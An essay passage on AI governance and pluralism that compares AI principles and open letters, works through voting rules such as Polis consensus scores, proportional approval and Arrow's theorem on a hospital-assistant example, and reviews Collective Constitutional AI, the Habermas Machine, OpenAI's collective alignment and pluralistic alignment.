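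The forum may explain the difference from New Delhi as well as the bargaining does, since diplomats at the Human Rights Council are there to discuss human rights and could hardly leave them out. Governments that endorsed a declaration without human rights language in February let a resolution full of it pass in October, but they might not have accepted the same language at a summit about growth and development.

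### The Dumfries House Principles

Few or none of the company documents from 2016 to 2019 that Rudschies and colleagues read named freedom, dignity, democracy, contestability or sustainability. A set of principles from December 2026 can be used to check whether companies accept these concerns later.

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed a text with them in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

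Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, which in short are:

1. AI is essential to human progress.
2. Caution is common sense with the most advanced systems.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those who hold power over AI should answer for it.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
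7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work, which supports human dignity.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

The list looks like a compromise. The first heading endorses AI and sets no requirement that anyone could break, so it is easy to see why companies would want it. Their critics got accountability, the environment and a fair share of the burdens. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the text also refers to "potential existential risks", so it covers long-term worries as well as worries about jobs.

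Each heading has practical implications, some more specific. According to Thesis9, those affected should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about matters like health, schooling, justice or security. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. Companies that build data centres without involving local communities, or that damage the environment, may find their projects unsustainable.

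The next table shows where the five concerns appear in each of the four texts. For the Dumfries House Principles, it covers the headings and the implications just described.

| Concern | Paris | New Delhi | Resolution 63/15 | Dumfries House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Not named | Not named | Freedom of opinion and expression | Not named |
| Dignity | Not named | Not named | Should remain central to AI | Named in connection with work |
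| Democracy | Not named | Only "democratic" access to AI | Participation in public affairs | Not named, though power should be accountable |
| Sustainability | A main priority | Energy efficiency | Right to a healthy environment | AI must serve the environment |
| Contestability | Not named | Not named | Effective remedies | Appeal to a human in the gravest decisions |

Three of the five concerns that companies used to neglect have therefore entered a text that companies helped to write. Contestability is the most impressive, because an appeal to a human costs money and somebody can check whether a company offers one. Dignity has a smaller place, since a heading about dignified work does not stop a company from degrading its users. Freedom and democracy are still missing from the headings.

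This is some evidence that a concern left off early lists can return, but the comparison is flawed. Rudschies and colleagues studied documents that companies wrote on their own, whereas officials, academics and campaigners helped write the Dumfries House text, and the King presided over it. That text might have included dignity and the environment even if no company had changed its mind. The Ditchley Foundation also names the companies as participants rather than signatories, and quotes an OpenAI executive who welcomes the result.

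The King's influence as host is particularly plausible on the environment, which he has championed for decades. ABC News reports that he told the September meeting that "harmony" with nature was relevant to AI. In D'Cruz (2026), *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, the King's own foundation describes the framework as "environmentally conscious". Local opposition to data centres had also given companies a commercial reason to take the subject seriously, which they did not have in 2019. A better test will come when the same companies revise their own principles without the King's involvement. If Amazon or Nvidia then includes a right to appeal to a human, that concern will have taken hold.

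Pluralists also care how these concerns came to be included. The King, who is outside the industry, had enough influence to put dignity and the environment on the agenda. This is roughly what Rudschies and colleagues hoped deliberation between actor groups would achieve, but few neglected groups have such an influential advocate. The King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement, but nobody outside the talks can tell which concerns the participants raised and then abandoned. Confidentiality probably made it easier for companies to concede points, since they could do so without appearing to give in. It also removed the record of dissent that Fazelpour and Fleisher, and Mushkani, would want the drafters to keep.

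The Ditchley Foundation does not intend the principles as regulation, and nobody enforces them or checks whether companies follow them. In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praises the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values. A text that nobody will enforce can raise questions that no legislature could settle, such as how people should relate to intelligent machines. But companies also give up little by supporting such a text, which makes the range of companies behind this one less remarkable.

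Thesis9 reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but argued that recent cyberattacks show companies can't keep acting as though the decisions were theirs alone. Thesis9 suggests a more modest use for the principles. If a company that helped write them later removes every route to a human appeal, journalists and regulators can quote the text against it. This would work for the appeal, which is specific, but much less well for "prudence", because a company can describe almost any release as prudent.

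### Four open letters

Campaigners and researchers often agree without negotiating. In the second half of 2026, four groups published open letters asking for stronger oversight of AI. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares them. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps lead the project behind one of the letters.

| Letter | Signatories | Emphasis |
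|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | 1,386 employees of leading AI companies | Competition drives companies and countries to move too fast; the US government should help buy time |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September) | More than 200 academics, civil society representatives and evaluators | Outside evaluators need proper conditions for their work, which should become standard and enforceable |
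| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Shared standards should make evaluations comparable between countries |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (October) | 84 academics, civil society organisations and experts, mostly from outside the West | Competition worsens social and economic inequality and outpaces regulators |

All four letters respond at least partly to how fast AI is advancing, and all treat independent oversight as essential. Three call for shared standards. The fourth is from company employees, who ask the American government for time to deal with new risks. In Pielemeier's comparison, the letter from mostly non-Western signatories stands out for connecting the pace of AI with existing inequalities and with governments that lack the capacity to regulate.

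The agreement on oversight is more convincing than much of the overlap between older lists of principles. The groups organised separately, and few people signed more than one letter, so copying is a less likely explanation. The groups also had different interests. Employees of AI companies asked for oversight of their own industry, though they might have preferred to be left alone. The evaluators' support is less surprising, since more oversight means more work for them.

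Independent oversight also demands more than a statement that AI should benefit humanity, because it requires companies to let someone else examine what they do. The four groups may still want different overseers. The employees look to the US government, the evaluators want better terms for specialist organisations, and the signatories of *Centering Human Rights* want everyone concerned to take part. A company could satisfy the evaluators by opening its models to three expert groups in California without giving a campaigner in Nairobi any more say.

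Merging the letters by keeping only what all four share would drop the concern about inequality. Counting signatures would put that concern at a greater disadvantage, because the company employees supply about three quarters of the total. Yet the demands hardly conflict, since a government can slow development, set common standards for evaluators and help poorer countries regulate at the same time. A joint letter could therefore contain everything in the four, if each group cared enough about its own demands to endorse the others'. Pielemeier sees the separate letters as a sign that the groups have not coordinated, and hopes they will now work together.

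## Can a procedure find shared rules without outvoting minorities?

Campaigners can publish four separate letters, but a hospital with one AI assistant needs one set of rules. Someone has to turn many people's opinions into those rules, and how they count the opinions can determine whose concerns the rules include.

Suppose a city asks 100 residents how its hospitals' assistant should behave. Eighty speak the majority language, 20 speak a minority language, and the two groups tend to vote differently. They consider three statements:

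- A: The assistant may learn from patients' records unless they object.
- B: The assistant must tell patients that it is a machine.
- C: The assistant must offer a human interpreter to anyone who speaks the minority language.

| Statement | Large group (80) | Small group (20) | All 100 | Two groups' support multiplied | Support in the less favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 | 10% |
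| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 | 65% |
| C | 5% | 95% | 23% | 0.05 | 5% |

A majority count keeps A and B. It drops C, which has 23 supporters, 19 of them in the small group.

### Rules that reward agreement across groups

Polis, an open-source platform that many governments have used for consultations, counts differently. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software sorts people into opinion groups by how they voted. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains, it can then look for statements that people are likely to approve both inside and outside any given group. Its group-informed consensus score multiplies the groups' levels of support. With two groups, the score is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, would both agree. On this score, B comes first with 0.42, far ahead of A.

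*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) scores each statement by its support in the least favourable group, and so also puts B first. The two rules can produce different rankings because multiplying lets high support in one group make up for low support in another. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other beats one with 60% in both if the scores are multiplied (0.48 against 0.36), but loses if only the lower figure counts.

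Both rules ignore the groups' sizes, which stops the large group from imposing A. The small group could keep A off the list even if it had only five members. But the large group can block C in the same way, so neither group can add anything that it alone wants. Even B falls well short of an overlapping consensus, since 35 of the 100 residents did not support it.

The protection also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it put all 100 residents in one group, group-informed consensus would equal overall support, and A would win with 0.74. These rules do not protect a minority that is too small or too scattered to form its own group.

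### Giving the small group a place

A city that wants a list of five statements could choose them as if filling five seats in a parliament. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) apply the theory of committee elections to platforms like Polis. They point out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, a list of the most popular comments contains only the first set. Under a proportional rule, a fifth of the participants can claim one of the five places if they agree on a statement, so C's 23 supporters are enough to put it on the list.

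Whether they get C depends on what the rule guarantees. The weakest guarantee, justified representation, requires that whenever 20 people all agree with some statement, at least one of them agrees with something on the list. In the small group, 13 people support B and 19 support C, so at least 12 support both. At most 11 of C's 23 supporters can therefore reject B, so any 20 of them include someone who supports B. A list that includes B meets the guarantee for C's supporters even if it leaves out C.

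Extended justified representation sets a stronger requirement for larger groups. If forty people are entitled to two places on the list and all agree with the same two statements, at least one of them must agree with two or more statements on the list. For a group entitled to only one place, the requirement is the same as under justified representation.

Proportional approval voting, which meets the extended standard, can also leave C out. For each person, it gives a list one point for the first statement they support, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on, then picks the list with the most points. For simplicity, suppose that all 80 members of the large group support five statements like A, all 20 members of the small group support C, and everyone supports B.

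| List of five | Points from large group | Points from small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five like A | 182.7 | 0 | 182.7 |
| Four like A, and C | 166.7 | 20 | 186.7 |
| B and four like A | 182.7 | 20 | 202.7 |
| B, three like A, and C | 166.7 | 30 | 196.7 |

If nobody had proposed B, C would have won a place. With B available, the best list is B and four statements like A, because B already gives the small group a statement it supports. The rule counts all approvals equally, so the result would be the same even if these 20 people cared far more about an interpreter than about a notice saying "I am a machine".

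To be sure of getting C, the small group needs a guarantee that covers statements that set it apart. Under such a guarantee, every group with a fifth of the participants would get one place for a statement that most of its members support and most other people do not, however many common statements the list already contains. Polis has a similar procedure, which represents each opinion group by comments that distinguish it from the others. Halpern and colleagues think this procedure has produced interesting results but note that it offers no rigorous guarantee. It also relies on the software to find the right groups.

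Another difficulty is that each person votes on only a few statements. When Taiwan used Polis to discuss rules for ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments and voted on about 11 each. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the platform decides in advance which statements to show to whom, then for some list lengths the number of voters it needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, so doubling the statements would multiply the voters needed by about 2,000. They propose showing newcomers the statements that look promising from earlier votes, which requires far fewer voters but lets early voters influence what later ones see.

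### Other ways to admit C

A proportional rule would admit C whether it was cruel or fair. If the 20 members of the small group wanted the assistant to turn away gay patients, they would have the same claim to a place. The city could instead protect certain rights before anyone votes. Patients would then get an interpreter whatever the large group thinks, because they cannot consent to treatment they do not understand. But if a majority writes the list of rights, the small group may lose at that stage.

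Local variation would let hospitals in the districts where the small group lives adopt C on their own. This works well for interpreters if those hospitals can pay for them. It would do little for minority speakers in other districts, or for a minority spread evenly across the city.

The least demanding option is to publish C as a dissent, with the number of people who supported it and their reasons. This doesn't get any patient an interpreter, but the hospital can no longer say it did not know, and the next review can start from the record.

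### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is tempting to look for a better formula, but Arrow's theorem of 1951, one of Gabriel's reasons for doubting that AI could simply add up everyone's preferences, limits the search. With three or more options to rank, these are the conditions that no method can meet together:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
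- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting can fail because its results can form a cycle, in which every option loses to another. If 35 people rank A above B above C, 33 rank B above C above A, and 32 rank C above A above B, then A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35.

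This does not happen in the hospital example. If all 80 members of the large group rank A above B above C, the majority's ranking is consistent and the small group loses every time. Arrow's theorem is about consistency, so it does not explain why minorities get outvoted, and a method the theorem didn't apply to could still outvote them.

The theorem does not apply where opinions fall into patterns that never produce a cycle, or where a city chooses to give up one of the conditions. It also does not apply directly to group-informed consensus, because that method uses approvals instead of rankings. A similar problem can still arise, however. The software forms its groups from the votes on all the statements, so adding a fourth statement could redraw the groups and change the order of A and B.

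Amartya Sen found a related conflict in 1970 that matters for protected rights. Suppose only one person can have an AI companion. Ann disapproves of AI companions and would prefer that nobody had it, but she would rather have it herself than see Bob have it. Bob would most like Ann to have it, then himself, then nobody. If each of them may decide whether to use it, Ann refuses and Bob accepts, even though both would have preferred Ann to have it. Rights can therefore block an outcome that everyone prefers to the one that results, which is a reason to choose rights carefully rather than abandon them.

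*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) treats unanimity as the part of combining preferences that survives such results. When everyone affected prefers an option and every relevant authority permits it, an AI system should choose it. This rule is hard to dispute but seldom applies. For example, none of the three statements about the hospital has unanimous support.

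Developers who would rather not pick a formula may already be using one. Libert and colleagues cite research showing that the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings implicitly applies the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used group-informed consensus to write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model, which they believe was the first language model trained on principles that the public chose together. The project built on Anthropic's existing method, in which developers write a "constitution" of principles and train a model to prefer answers that fit them.

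The team recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. It excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had produced poor data in a pilot. Participants first saw 21 example statements, voted on at least 30 statements and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, hateful, unclear or irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

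Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The team ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and took the highest-ranked until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups therefore needed 85% in each. Even if one group was unanimous, the statement needed at least 72.3% support in the other, so B, with 65%, would have failed.

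The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell below the cutoff, including all the highly divisive ones. The lowest scored 0.04, about the same as C. The excluded statements had no influence on the model, but the team published the voting data, so a record of them remains. The team had considered keeping every statement and weighting each by its score in training, which would have given C about a ninth of B's weight.

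*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. This is unfair to the formula, since the larger group could not have passed anything alone, but it is a reasonable worry about minorities within the two groups. Fifty people with a shared concern could easily have been outvoted in a group of several hundred. Nobody can check, because the recruitment company's tools did not cover race and the team chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of seeming to speak for those groups.

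The public constitution did include one minority concern, that answers should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention this. Rules that reward agreement across groups can serve a minority well when other people sympathise with it.

The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half of their ideas. The two performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model, trained on principles that both groups accepted, showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, especially disability. But its answers to opinion surveys were slightly less like those of Americans than the other model's were, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more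 often declined to give an opinion.

Participants never discussed the statements with one another, and the team left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The experiment also had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to write statements of common ground instead of selecting existing ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the mediator, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher, with 5,734 people in Britain.

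Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. The participants ranked these, wrote private criticisms of the top one, and then ranked revised versions.

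People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with brief training and a promised bonus, so this is weak evidence about professional mediators. After using the machine, groups moved about eight percentage points closer to agreement on average. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people instead only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change.

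To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. The first statements gave minority views a weight of 0.29, exactly in proportion, and the revised ones gave them 0.36. The criticisms therefore moved the statements toward the minority, but the revised statements were still much closer to the majority.

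Participants' own positions moved the other way, shifting on average towards the majority's. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. A minority could therefore gain influence over the group's statement while losing supporters. The shift may have happened because the majority had better arguments, or because dissenters find it easier to give way once a statement has acknowledged their views. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

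A weight of 0.36 is also an average position, so it cannot show whether any particular request succeeded. "Some of us want interpreters" and "we want interpreters in the main hospital" might score alike. Outside judges saw no significant difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view, but the statements they judged were written before the machine had received any criticisms.

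Tessler and colleagues respond to doubts about consensus by saying that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". On that reading, the machine is good at including dissenting views in the statement itself.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Volpe, who argues that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. Participants also wrote only to the machine, not to each other. Rudschies and colleagues hoped that rival groups would understand one another through imagination and sympathy, and a good summary may produce only part of that understanding.

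### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. The follow-up to the Habermas Machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), is mainly about how to extend the method to large groups without making it less fair. It treats the formula for combining rankings as something designers can adjust. An earlier version of the system could weigh everyone's preferences equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person. But minorities can lose out before any rankings are combined. The paper warns that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language, as the people who want C do in the hospital example.

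Other researchers are reducing how much people take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants still have to read, write and come back even when an AI mediates. One method tested in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) gives a language model short profiles of 20 sampled voters, with details such as age, race, occupation, religion and politics, and asks it to choose the best bridging statement. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 20 includes none of its members. When the sample does include one, the model has to guess from a profile what that person thinks about interpreters.

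*Habermolt* credits Fish and colleagues (2025) with a way to choose a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, even when people express those opinions in their own words instead of voting on a fixed list.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 sensitive prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

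An average agreement of 80% could hide an excluded minority. The study would have found the same average if everyone disagreed on a fifth of the questions, or if 80 people in every 100 agreed on everything and the other 20 on nothing. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, but we can't tell from the average alone. OpenAI focused on preferences that were shared across participants, and left to future research the disagreements for which "no single default will satisfy everyone".

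OpenAI also kept the final decision. Researchers and an AI system turned the rankings into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It had some good reasons for caution. For example, people who judge one answer at a time may not consider that a rule permitting that answer could also permit political manipulation on a huge scale. Still, this process gives the public less power than Collective Constitutional AI did, where votes determined which ideas went into the constitution. In 2026 OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

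Anthropic's staff have continued to write the constitution for Claude, the company's AI. In a talk at Yale in March 2026, Carlsmith mentioned having helped write it (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

All of these methods record only the views of people who take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. A consultation about AI that uses AI may therefore lose the people most likely to object.

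### Pluralistic alignment

OpenAI suggests it may one day offer several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values. This is a form of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve or represent people whose values differ. If the assistant can treat people differently, the city may not have to choose between A and C. Libert and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues (2024), who distinguish three versions of pluralistic alignment. Each would handle a question about interpreters differently.

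| Version | What the system does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable views | Explains the case for and against paying for interpreters |
| Steerable | Adapts to a chosen user or perspective | Offers an interpreter to patients who want one |
| Distributional | Gives answers in the same proportions as the population | Supports interpreters in 23% of its answers |

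Each suits some tasks. Someone writing an essay about language rights would benefit from seeing the range of views, and a researcher using a model to simulate a survey needs the right proportions. The distributional version would be useless for a hospital's decisions, because a patient who needs an interpreter would have only a 23% chance of getting one. Steering is the most promising for C because it gives the small group what it wants and barely affects anyone else's conversations.

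Designing an AI assistant to accommodate different views does not remove the need for shared rules. Interpreters cost money that a hospital could spend elsewhere, so someone has to set the budget. Someone must also decide which views are reasonable enough to present, whose proportions to copy (the city's, the country's or those of the patients), and what no user may steer the assistant to do. A patient can choose a blunter tone without affecting anyone else, but a father who steers the assistant to hide a diagnosis from his adult daughter affects her too. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that such questions belong to institutions and that engineering alone cannot solve them. The people a system affects most may have the least power to correct it, as when software uses biased arrest records to direct police to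 neighbourhoods.

Pluralistic alignment also assumes that a system will act consistently on the values it has been given. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas, such as whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. They reworded each dilemma without changing anything morally relevant, and in the worst case this changed how often a model chose an option by 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three dilemmas. The city's vote does little for a patient if the assistant offers an interpreter after one wording of a request but not after another.

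In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes taking some of the largest decisions away from AI companies and giving them to a citizens' assembly. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading laboratories and national governments. That would answer the complaint that OpenAI judges its own work, but the assembly would still need a voting rule. A people that makes up 1% of humanity would have about ten members in an assembly of 1,000, and under majority rule they would need 491 others to agree with them.
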